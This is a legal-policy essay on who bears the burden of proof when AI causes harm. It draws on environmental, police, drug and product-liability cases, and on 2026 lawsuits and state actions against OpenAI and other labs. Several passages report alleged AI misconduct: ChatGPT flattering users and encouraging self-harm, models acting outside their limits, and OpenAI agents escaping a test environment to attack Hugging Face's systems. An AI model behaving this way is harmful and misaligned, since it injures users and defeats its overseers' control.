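The Court of Justice held that people must be able to challenge a defective assessment as well as a missing one. A national court may disregard a defect that made no difference to the outcome, but it must reach that view "without in any way making the burden of proof fall on the applicant". It must rely on evidence from the developer and the authorities and on the rest of the case file. It must also consider how serious the defect was, especially whether it deprived the public of information or of a chance to take part.

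The European judges reasoned that environmental assessments are technical and the procedures complex, so a member of the public would find it excessively difficult to prove what a better assessment would have led to. Breyer had also worried about asking someone to prove the nearly unprovable, but he was concerned about the burden on the government department rather than on the citizen.

The Court's ruling is unclear about how sure a judge must be that a defect did not affect the decision. In one passage, a national court may disregard a defect if it is "conceivable" that the decision would have been the same. In another, the court must be in a position to conclude that the decision would have been the same. Almost any decision could conceivably have been the same, so the first version would excuse nearly every defect and the second far fewer. The Court also does not state explicitly who loses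 if the case file doesn't settle the question, though its ban on burdening the challenger implies that the authority does. Germany has since legislated that if a court cannot establish whether an error of this kind influenced the decision, it must presume that it did.

The strongest practical objection to the ruling is that wider rights to sue could delay projects. The Court accepted that they could, but regarded such delay as an inherent part of checking that decisions are lawful.

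### Two British approaches

The UK Supreme Court considered *Altrip* in *Champion v North Norfolk District Council* (2015). A malting company wanted to build two grain silos and a lorry park near the River Wensum, a protected river in Norfolk. The council gave permission without a formal environmental assessment because it considered polluted water from the site unlikely to harm the river, but it attached conditions for monitoring and dealing with pollution. Matthew Champion, a local objector, took the council to court.

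The judges agreed with Champion that the council should have carried out a formal assessment, but let the permission stand. Lord Carnwath said that the public had been able to comment, and that the official bodies responsible for water and nature had examined the pollution risk at length and were satisfied. He saw nothing to suggest that doing the same work within the formal procedure would have changed the decision.

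A critic could reply that if a challenger loses because the judge finds nothing to suggest a different decision, the challenger has in effect borne the burden of proof, which *Altrip* forbids. The better defence of the ruling is that the council's full file showed Lord Carnwath that experts had investigated the risk under another name. If nobody had studied the water, he could not have learned from the file what a study would have found.

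Parliament took a different route when it added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. Judges reviewing a public body's conduct could already refuse a remedy if the result would inevitably have been the same without the error. The government complained that claimants were using technical errors to delay projects, so Parliament lowered the threshold from "inevitably" to "highly likely". A judge can still grant a remedy for reasons of "exceptional public interest". Opponents in the House of Lords argued that the change would let public bodies escape the consequences of acting unlawfully.

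The courts have been wary of the test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by adopting a policy in favour of a third runway at Heathrow without considering the Paris climate agreement. It refused to find it highly likely that the policy would have been the same otherwise. The judges said that when a government has approached a decision in the wrong way, it will often be difficult or impossible to be that confident about the result, and a court that tries may end up judging the merits of the policy. The Supreme Court reversed the decision later that year because it found that ministers had made no legal error, so it did not need to apply the test.

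This caution protects challengers but also exposes a weakness in section 31(2A), which requires judges to predict political decisions they believe they should stay out of.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The British case closest to AI is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The police had been using cameras and software to compare faces in crowds with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected after the police used the system near him in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

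One of Bridges's complaints was about bias. British public authorities must by law consider the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions. Bridges's expert explained that such software can make more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities if the developer trained it on too few of their faces. A witness from the supplier said that the training set was balanced, but the supplier treated the details as a commercial secret, so the police could not check. The police could not settle the question from their own records of false matches either, because the system deleted the faces of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew who had been in the crowd.

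A lower court had dismissed the complaint because the force had no reason to suspect bias when it began its trial of the software. The Court of Appeal thought the duty required the force to find out. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and it could not pass that responsibility to the supplier. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but Bridges did not have to prove that it was, or that a proper check would have stopped the police from using the cameras.

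A duty to investigate can be easy to satisfy, because an authority that finds some bias, considers it seriously and goes ahead for stated reasons may well have complied. Bridges also won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which did not ban the technology. The missing test results were not published until 2023, so if the court had required Bridges to prove bias in 2020, he would have needed evidence that did not yet exist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but at looser ones the software wrongly matched Black people more often.

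### Medicines and the misled regulator

In 1995 Michigan made it almost impossible for injured patients to sue over a medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Supporters of the law thought that juries should not second-guess the regulator. The law made an exception for companies that had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information they had to give the FDA, but patients also had to show that the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. Patients therefore had to prove what a regulator that was not a party to the lawsuit would have decided.

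The Supreme Court then made this kind of proof harder in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that bone screws implanted in their spines had injured them. The FDA had twice refused to clear the device for use in the spine before the manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, obtained clearance for screws and plates intended for the long bones of the arms and legs. The patients claimed that Buckman had misled the FDA about the real purpose, and that the screws would not have reached them without the deception.

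All nine justices rejected the claim. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter, and that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish deception. He added that if juries in every state could decide whether a company had deceived the agency, companies would submit many unnecessary documents to it to protect themselves. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case would have been different if the FDA itself had found the fraud and acted on it.

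Federal courts then disagreed about what this meant for Michigan. One appeals court ruled in 2004 that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found that the company had deceived it. Another disagreed in 2006, in a case about Rezulin, a diabetes drug that its maker withdrew after it caused liver failure. The court said that those patients were bringing ordinary injury claims and that the deception mattered only because it defeated the company's legal shield. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the disagreement unresolved. Michigan repealed the shield, effective in 2024.

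Relying on the FDA's own finding is a problem because a successfully deceived agency is the least likely to know it was deceived. But a jury asked to predict what the FDA would have done must reconstruct the judgment of scientists who may have weighed many other considerations, and different juries might reach opposite answers about the same drug.

Drug companies have faced the same difficulty when they relied on a hypothetical decision themselves. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after being injected with an anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that the FDA would not have let it add a stronger warning to the label. The Supreme Court required "clear evidence" of this, which Wyeth did not have.

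### What carries over to AI

Many of these rulings depended on the records that public authorities keep. Lord Carnwath had the council's file, so he could conclude that a formal assessment would have changed nothing. Under *Altrip*, judges must use the file instead of the challenger's evidence. A private AI release often comes with neither a file nor stated reasons. If a court followed *Altrip*, a developer with no file would lose, since the judge would have nothing to show that the flaw was harmless. Under *Shinseki*, the lack of a file would probably help the developer. The reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office are the nearest thing to an official file on a model, though they cover the risks better than the company's reasons for accepting them.

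In AI cases, Breyer's argument about who can better explain the harm also favors putting the burden on the developer. Unlike a veteran, who knows what he would have done with a better letter, a user injured by a chatbot doesn't know what an unreleased test would have shown or how the company's executives would have reacted. *Altrip* is therefore the better guide, since its reasons apply at least as strongly to tests of advanced AI as to studies of a flood scheme. The opposing point from *Shinseki*, that nobody should have to prove a negative, is somewhat weaker when a developer can rerun a test.

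The judges' deference to public bodies carries over much less well to AI companies. Judges gave the Surface Transportation Board the benefit of the doubt because Congress had assigned it the job of approving railways, and English judges hesitate to predict ministers' decisions because ministers answer to Parliament. Nobody has given AI companies the job of deciding how much risk the public should bear. Judges also routinely predict private decisions, such as what a company would have done if a contract had been honoured. Expertise is the one reason for deference that partly applies, since judges are badly placed to decide which evaluation of a model is adequate, but the developer's experts work for a company that profits from the release.

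A court that finds an environmental study flawed can send it back to the agency and leave the approval in place. Since most AI releases need no approval, a judge seeking the same result would need some other legal power to order the company to repeat the test while the model stayed available. Once many businesses depend on a model, its developer can argue, like the owner of the James River power line, that withdrawing it would do more damage than the missing test. The argument is stronger if customers have no alternative than if they can go back to an earlier model, as ChatGPT's users did within days of the flattering update.

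*Bridges* applies directly where a British public authority uses AI. A police force or hospital that buys a model cannot rely on the developer's word that the model treats different groups equally, even if the developer regards the evidence as a trade secret. It has to ask for the evidence or run its own tests. But this equality duty binds the authority, not the developer, and it does not cover risks other than discrimination, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Like *Bridges*, SB 53 penalises a flaw whatever its effect, but it mostly holds a developer to its own promises, while the equality duty applies whether or not the police have promised anything.

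*Buckman* may become relevant if the United States starts to license AI models. Under a plan like Anthropic's, an injured user might claim that the developer hid a bad result and that the government would otherwise have stopped the release. The developer could argue, as drug makers have, that only the federal agency may complain of the deception. Congress could prevent this by stating in the licensing law that injured users may still bring such claims.

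## What an injured person must show

A person who sues for damages has to connect the company's mistake to their own injury. The usual claim in US law is negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not. If the alleged mistake is a rushed safety review, proving causation means showing that a careful review would have found the danger, that the company would then have delayed or changed the product, and that the claimant would then have escaped the injury.

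All three steps were easy to prove in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US federal appeals case. Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey because their captains had no working radio receivers and missed the weather forecasts. Stations had broadcast the forecasts, one captain testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard them, and the barges would have been safe in a harbour. Receivers were not yet standard in the towing business, but the court ruled that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue that courts would judge AI developers by reasonable practice rather than common practice. Under that standard, a developer could not defend a thin review just by showing that its rivals' reviews were equally thin.

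### Multiplying the three steps

In most AI cases every step is uncertain. Suppose a careful review would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding the danger. If the review had found it, there is a 75 per cent chance that the company would have delayed or changed the product, and if the company had done so, a 70 per cent chance that the claimant would have escaped injury. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, so the claimant should lose. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of just over 79 per cent for the claimant to win.

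Judges do not ask jurors to do this calculation. In California, jurors decide whether the company's carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Carelessness normally does not count as one if the same harm would have happened without it. A juror who considers each step separately and finds each one likely may decide that the carelessness was a substantial factor, even though the whole chain is less likely than not. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to make jurors consider the chain as a whole.

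A claimant has a stronger case if a review did find the danger. The alleged mistake in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was in reviewing a user's account, not a model. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months before the attack. The claimants say that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. If the claimants are right, nobody has to guess what the review would have found or how executives would have reacted. The claimants would still have to show that a warning to the police would have prevented the shooting.

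### The suits over ChatGPT

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and his parents allege that it later encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch the model in May 2024, a day before a Google event.

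The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees had complained of a one-week test period. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. But the tests in that report concerned catastrophic dangers, such as help with making weapons. Running them for longer might have revealed nothing about how the model would talk to a distressed teenager over several months. To show that a careful review would have found the danger, the parents probably need to argue that OpenAI should have run a different test that used long conversations. OpenAI gave them some support in August 2025, when it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

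Other families have made similar claims. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes a suit in which the claimants say that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 suits, including Raine's, into one coordinated proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Raine's father opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over.

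Eight of the 12 cases were in the original request for coordination, which alleged that OpenAI had distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". Five of the eight concern deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. None had reached a verdict.

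States are also suing OpenAI, but they can seek penalties or court orders without proving that a particular person's injury would not otherwise have happened.

### Would the injury have happened anyway?

OpenAI's main answer to Raine's parents concerns the last step. In November 2025, it argued that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Jurors could accept that he was already at risk and still find for his parents, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause. They could not find for his parents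 if they thought he would have died in the same way without the chatbot.

General statistics tend to help the company. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Some of them would die by suicide whether or not they used a chatbot. Suppose researchers found that users at risk died at one and a half times the rate of similar people who did not use one. Two of every three deaths among the users would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular death would be one in three. The rate would have to more than double for that chance to pass one half. A federal appeals court applying California law used this reasoning in a 1995 case about a morning-sickness drug.

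People suing chatbot companies have evidence that patients suing drug makers rarely have, because the chat log records what the product told the person, often until the day of the death. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. He believes the chatbot convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The log can show influence, but it can also contain the company's best evidence, such as repeated advice to call a helpline.

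The families also face an older legal obstacle. California courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link to someone else's negligence, unless that negligence produced an impulse the person could not control.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a girl through the design of their platforms and awarded her millions of dollars, which gives the families some encouragement. Meta had blamed her problems on her family life. The jury therefore accepted that a product can be a substantial cause of psychological harm even when there are other plausible causes. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that the girl was "harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of the content she saw there.

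The jury did not have to decide what a better review would have found, because the claim was about Instagram's design. The verdict does not bind jurors in other cases, where claimants will have different histories, and Meta expected to win on appeal. Courts elsewhere may also be less receptive. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that a gambling company had made its customers addicted, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

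### Suing over the design

Most of the claims against OpenAI concern ChatGPT itself as well as how the company tested it. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, combines negligence with strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) gives claimants in California two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which Raine's parents are trying to do, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The California Supreme Court moved that burden to the company partly because manufacturers hold most of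 the technical evidence.

A claimant who sues over the design does not have to prove what a careful review would have found or what the executives would have done about it. In the example above, the claimant would only have to prove that a safer product would have prevented the injury. The chance of that is 70 per cent, so the claimant wins instead of losing.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege in a suit over her death that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The rulebook requires the models to refuse to reproduce copyrighted text, a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less weight to its guidance on medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore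 "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", an argument they can make without seeing any test logs. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it had since discontinued the model.

OpenAI responds to such claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. It made this argument in the California cases and again in October 2026 in a Florida federal court, where victims' families and survivors are suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). California's coordinated cases had not settled the question by December.

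The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit about a teenager's death and a different chatbot. In 2025 the judge let the claims proceed, treating the app as a product where they concerned its design but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she treated the chatbot as a product, while the second Mondaq article says that she left the question open. Both are partly right. The ruling came early in the case, and the parties settled before she reached the merits.

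Even if ChatGPT counts as a product, a defect may be hard to identify, because nobody can trace an answer to a particular line of code. The families' lawyers point instead to features that OpenAI chose, including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened flattery.

Four of the original eight suits use another argument that does not depend on the safety review. California courts presume that a company was careless if its violation of a law caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The families in these suits rely on the law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide. A violation of SB 53 would probably not give them the same presumption, because that Act is aimed at catastrophes.

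### What the review still proves

A claimant who sues over the design can still use evidence about the review to show what the company knew. A company's duty to warn users depends on the risks it knew about or, in California, could have discovered with the science of the time. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a federal suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a state suit over her death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as doubting that the state case would resolve the federal one. According to the Daily Journal, one reason was that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others. A test that showed only that ChatGPT flattered users might therefore not prove that OpenAI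 knew of either danger.

Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering, so testers' doubts about that update cannot show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. His parents would need evidence about earlier versions.

Proof that a company knew of a danger helps claimants most when they seek punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the company. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a teenager was severely burned when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a collision. Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness before the car went on sale, but managers decided against inexpensive repairs. The appeals court relied on that evidence in upholding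 $3.5 million in punitive damages.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) states that software is a product, even when the company runs it on its own computers. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, though four rules make this easier. They do not have to prove that the company was careless.

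1. Disclosure of evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
2. Presumed defect. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence. It must do the same if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.
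3. Presumed causal link. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
4. Technical complexity. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, the court must presume whichever is too hard to prove. The claimant must show that it is likely.

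The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity and says that claimants must argue, but need not prove, that their difficulties are excessive. Someone harmed by a chatbot would therefore still have to prove the damage and show that a defect and a causal link were likely, but would not have to explain how the model works.

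How much the presumption helps depends on the country. A German judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, which takes much more than a 51 per cent probability. If the judge thought it 70 per cent likely that a defect had caused an injury, the claimant would probably lose under the ordinary rule but could win with the presumption. Irish courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant with the same evidence would win without the presumption. The directive does not define "likely", and if courts took it to mean less than an even chance, the presumption would help Irish claimants too.

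A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A clean result from its own tests would not be enough. Member states may choose not to allow this defence. In a US negligence suit over a rushed review, by contrast, the claimant has to show that a careful review would have found the danger.

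Companies may argue that harmful advice from a chatbot is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A claimant could answer that the chatbot's software generated the advice, while the newspaper only printed it. The courts have not settled this point.

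The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier models stay under the 1985 rules unless an update substantially modifies them. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the person may be able to seek compensation from the state.

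The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that it had. The claimant would then have had to prove only that the output caused the damage. Of the European proposals, this one would have most helped people who blame a careless review, because it addressed the link between the review and the product's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore remain subject to each country's own rules on causation.

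### A presumption that the AI malfunctioned

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose that US courts presume a malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and someone uses it to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reached its decision. They argue that those best able to explain a decision should have to do so, and that companies should not benefit from opacity they designed.

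The proposal applies mainly to discrimination, including a current case about AI in hiring. A chatbot that talks to a teenager does not make a decision about him in the sense that a hiring system does about an applicant, so judges would have to extend the proposal before it could help a family like the Raines.

US product law already lets jurors infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only when it is defective, such as a wheel coming off a new car. That inference relies on everyday experience with cars, and nobody has comparable experience of how often users die after talking to a chatbot that works properly. With more than a million users a week showing signs of suicidal planning, many deaths will follow conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. A presumption based on the injury alone would blame those deaths on malfunctions.

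Developers might also be unable to rebut the presumption. They cannot fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so a strict judge might hold them liable for every harm. Some people would welcome that because they think whoever profits from an opaque product should pay for the damage it does. That reasoning supports strict liability, which courts could adopt openly without presuming a malfunction that may not have happened.

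A lenient judge might instead make the presumption nearly useless by letting the developer rebut it with any contrary evidence, as with ordinary presumptions in federal civil cases. The developer could then offer good results from its own safety review, and the claimant would have to show that the review was flawed.

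## What must be shown to stop a release or halt development

To keep a model off the market or stop a company from building it, a challenger has to persuade a judge or an official with the power to step in. Unlike someone suing for damages, the challenger has to argue about harm that has not happened yet. Between September and November 2026, Florida, eight other states, four nonprofits and California each asked a US court to restrain AI developers. The European Commission can already restrict a model, and members of Congress disagree about whether US officials should be able to do the same.

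### What a court asks before granting an injunction

A judge can grant a permanent injunction after a trial or a temporary one while the case continues. Temporary injunctions matter more here because a case can take years and developers release new models every few months. In US federal courts, whoever asks for a temporary injunction must show four things: that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that their hardship outweighs the other side's, and that the order would serve the public. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later.

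In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had required only that irreparable harm be possible. The Supreme Court said that irreparable harm had to be likely, and that even if it was, the Navy's need to train outweighed the danger to the whales.

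That rule makes it hard to stop an action that has a small chance of causing a disaster. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a formula that treats such cases differently. Let *P* be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *Hp* the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *Hd* the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant the order if *P* × *Hp* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *Hd*.

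Suppose a judge thinks a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that an order holding a model back until trial would cost the developer $3 billion. The order is justified if the expected harm to the public before trial is above (0.4 × 3) ÷ 0.6, or $2 billion. For a disaster that would cost $500 billion, a chance slightly above 1 in 250 is enough. Under *Winter*, the same evidence would fail, because a harm with so small a chance of happening is not likely. Few judges calculate this way, but the result can depend on whether a court treats likelihood as a separate requirement or weighs it against the size of the harm.

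### When a state sues

Some courts make it easier for a government to get an injunction than for anyone else. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a California county wanted to stop a company from accepting certain hazardous wastes at its disposal site in breach of local planning rules. The California Supreme Court ruled that if a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public authority shows it will probably prove a breach, judges should presume the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, as an AI company ordered to stop training its best model probably could. The judge then compares the actual harms.

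The US Supreme Court has been less generous to federal agencies. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces union rights, sought an order reinstating workers Starbucks had fired during a union campaign. A lower court had applied a looser test because the request came from the Board. The Supreme Court held that the usual four requirements apply unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A state's chances can therefore depend on whether its case stays in its own courts.

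A California judge who grants a private plaintiff a temporary injunction must require a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the court later decides that the order was wrong. Public authorities do not have to provide one. A group trying to stop the largest AI companies from releasing better models could not raise even a modest fraction of those losses.

### Florida's motion

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that interferes with the public's rights or safety. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in September that the federal courts had no jurisdiction over the case, so Florida's rules on injunctions apply.

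According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and marketing it as safe or reliable. He also wants ChatGPT to stop using the first person. He argues that because the Act expressly allows the state to seek injunctions, Florida only has to show a substantial likelihood of winning and does not have to prove irreparable harm separately.

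If the court agrees, Florida won't have to answer the hardest question, which is how likely a catastrophe is, but it will still have to show that OpenAI probably broke Florida law. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the June suit asked the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from claiming that ChatGPT is safe, limit its collection of children's data, and find that its sale of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. Proof that OpenAI misled parents would justify an order to stop misleading them, but it would be a much weaker reason to control which models its engineers train in California. For that part of the order, Florida probably needs the nuisance claim, and would have to show that developing models, not just selling ChatGPT, endangers Floridians.

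The motion lists incidents in which OpenAI's models acted outside their limits, and quotes warnings from people at the company. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's newest board member, had written that he did not think the company was on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people would stay in control of them. Uthmeier says the defendants have in effect endorsed his request, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

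Such statements are useful evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. They do not amount to consent, because an executive can want a rule for the whole industry without accepting an order that binds only his own company. OpenAI made the same argument in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, where its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies that covered every developer. He also said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

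The pause might help OpenAI in court, since a judge has less reason to act urgently against something that has already stopped. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough to start again. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether OpenAI's leadership or an outsider has to be convinced before OpenAI restarts. No ruling on the motion had become public by early December.

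### The eight states

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 4 August, the attorneys general of fifteen states, led by Iowa, sent the company the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). It said that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, and that its inability to control its products might pose an imminent risk. It demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that had led to the attack. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the demand would apply "unless and until OpenAI shows" that it can run such tests responsibly. The letter cannot force OpenAI to comply, but it shows that these officials wanted the company to bear the burden of proof.

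Six of the fifteen states were among the eight that sued OpenAI on 14 October. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each filed in its own courts, mostly under consumer protection law. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also allege public nuisance. Most of their accusations concern ChatGPT's effect on children and other vulnerable users. But according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some want to restrict self-improving models, which help to build better versions of themselves, unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* quotes Arkansas as asking the court to halt testing of advanced models "until adequate safeguards are implemented".

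To win their consumer protection claims, the states must prove that OpenAI deceived or mistreated consumers, and they have evidence for this in chat logs and advertisements. They do not have to prove that a self-improving model would be dangerous. One complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, alleges that the public "has suffered irreparable harm", including the loss of loved ones and a plausible threat of civilisational collapse. The deaths are much more closely connected to ChatGPT's past conduct than the threat of collapse is, and OpenAI's lawyers are bound to ask how misleading advertisements relate to a model that nobody has built.

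In its public response, which concerned children, OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, and again offered to work with states on rules for the industry. Arkansas's request has a particular difficulty because developers need testing to find out whether their safeguards are adequate. An order that stopped all tests could prevent OpenAI from ever meeting the condition for lifting it. An order against testing in environments that were not securely isolated would avoid this problem. The cases were still at an early stage in December.

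### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, in a San Francisco court. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current one.

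The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can sue under this law without having suffered a loss, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. That is difficult to show for a group that complains of a future disaster. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy on referrals. The staff time must be spent responding to a real threat to the group's work, and time spent preparing a lawsuit does not count.

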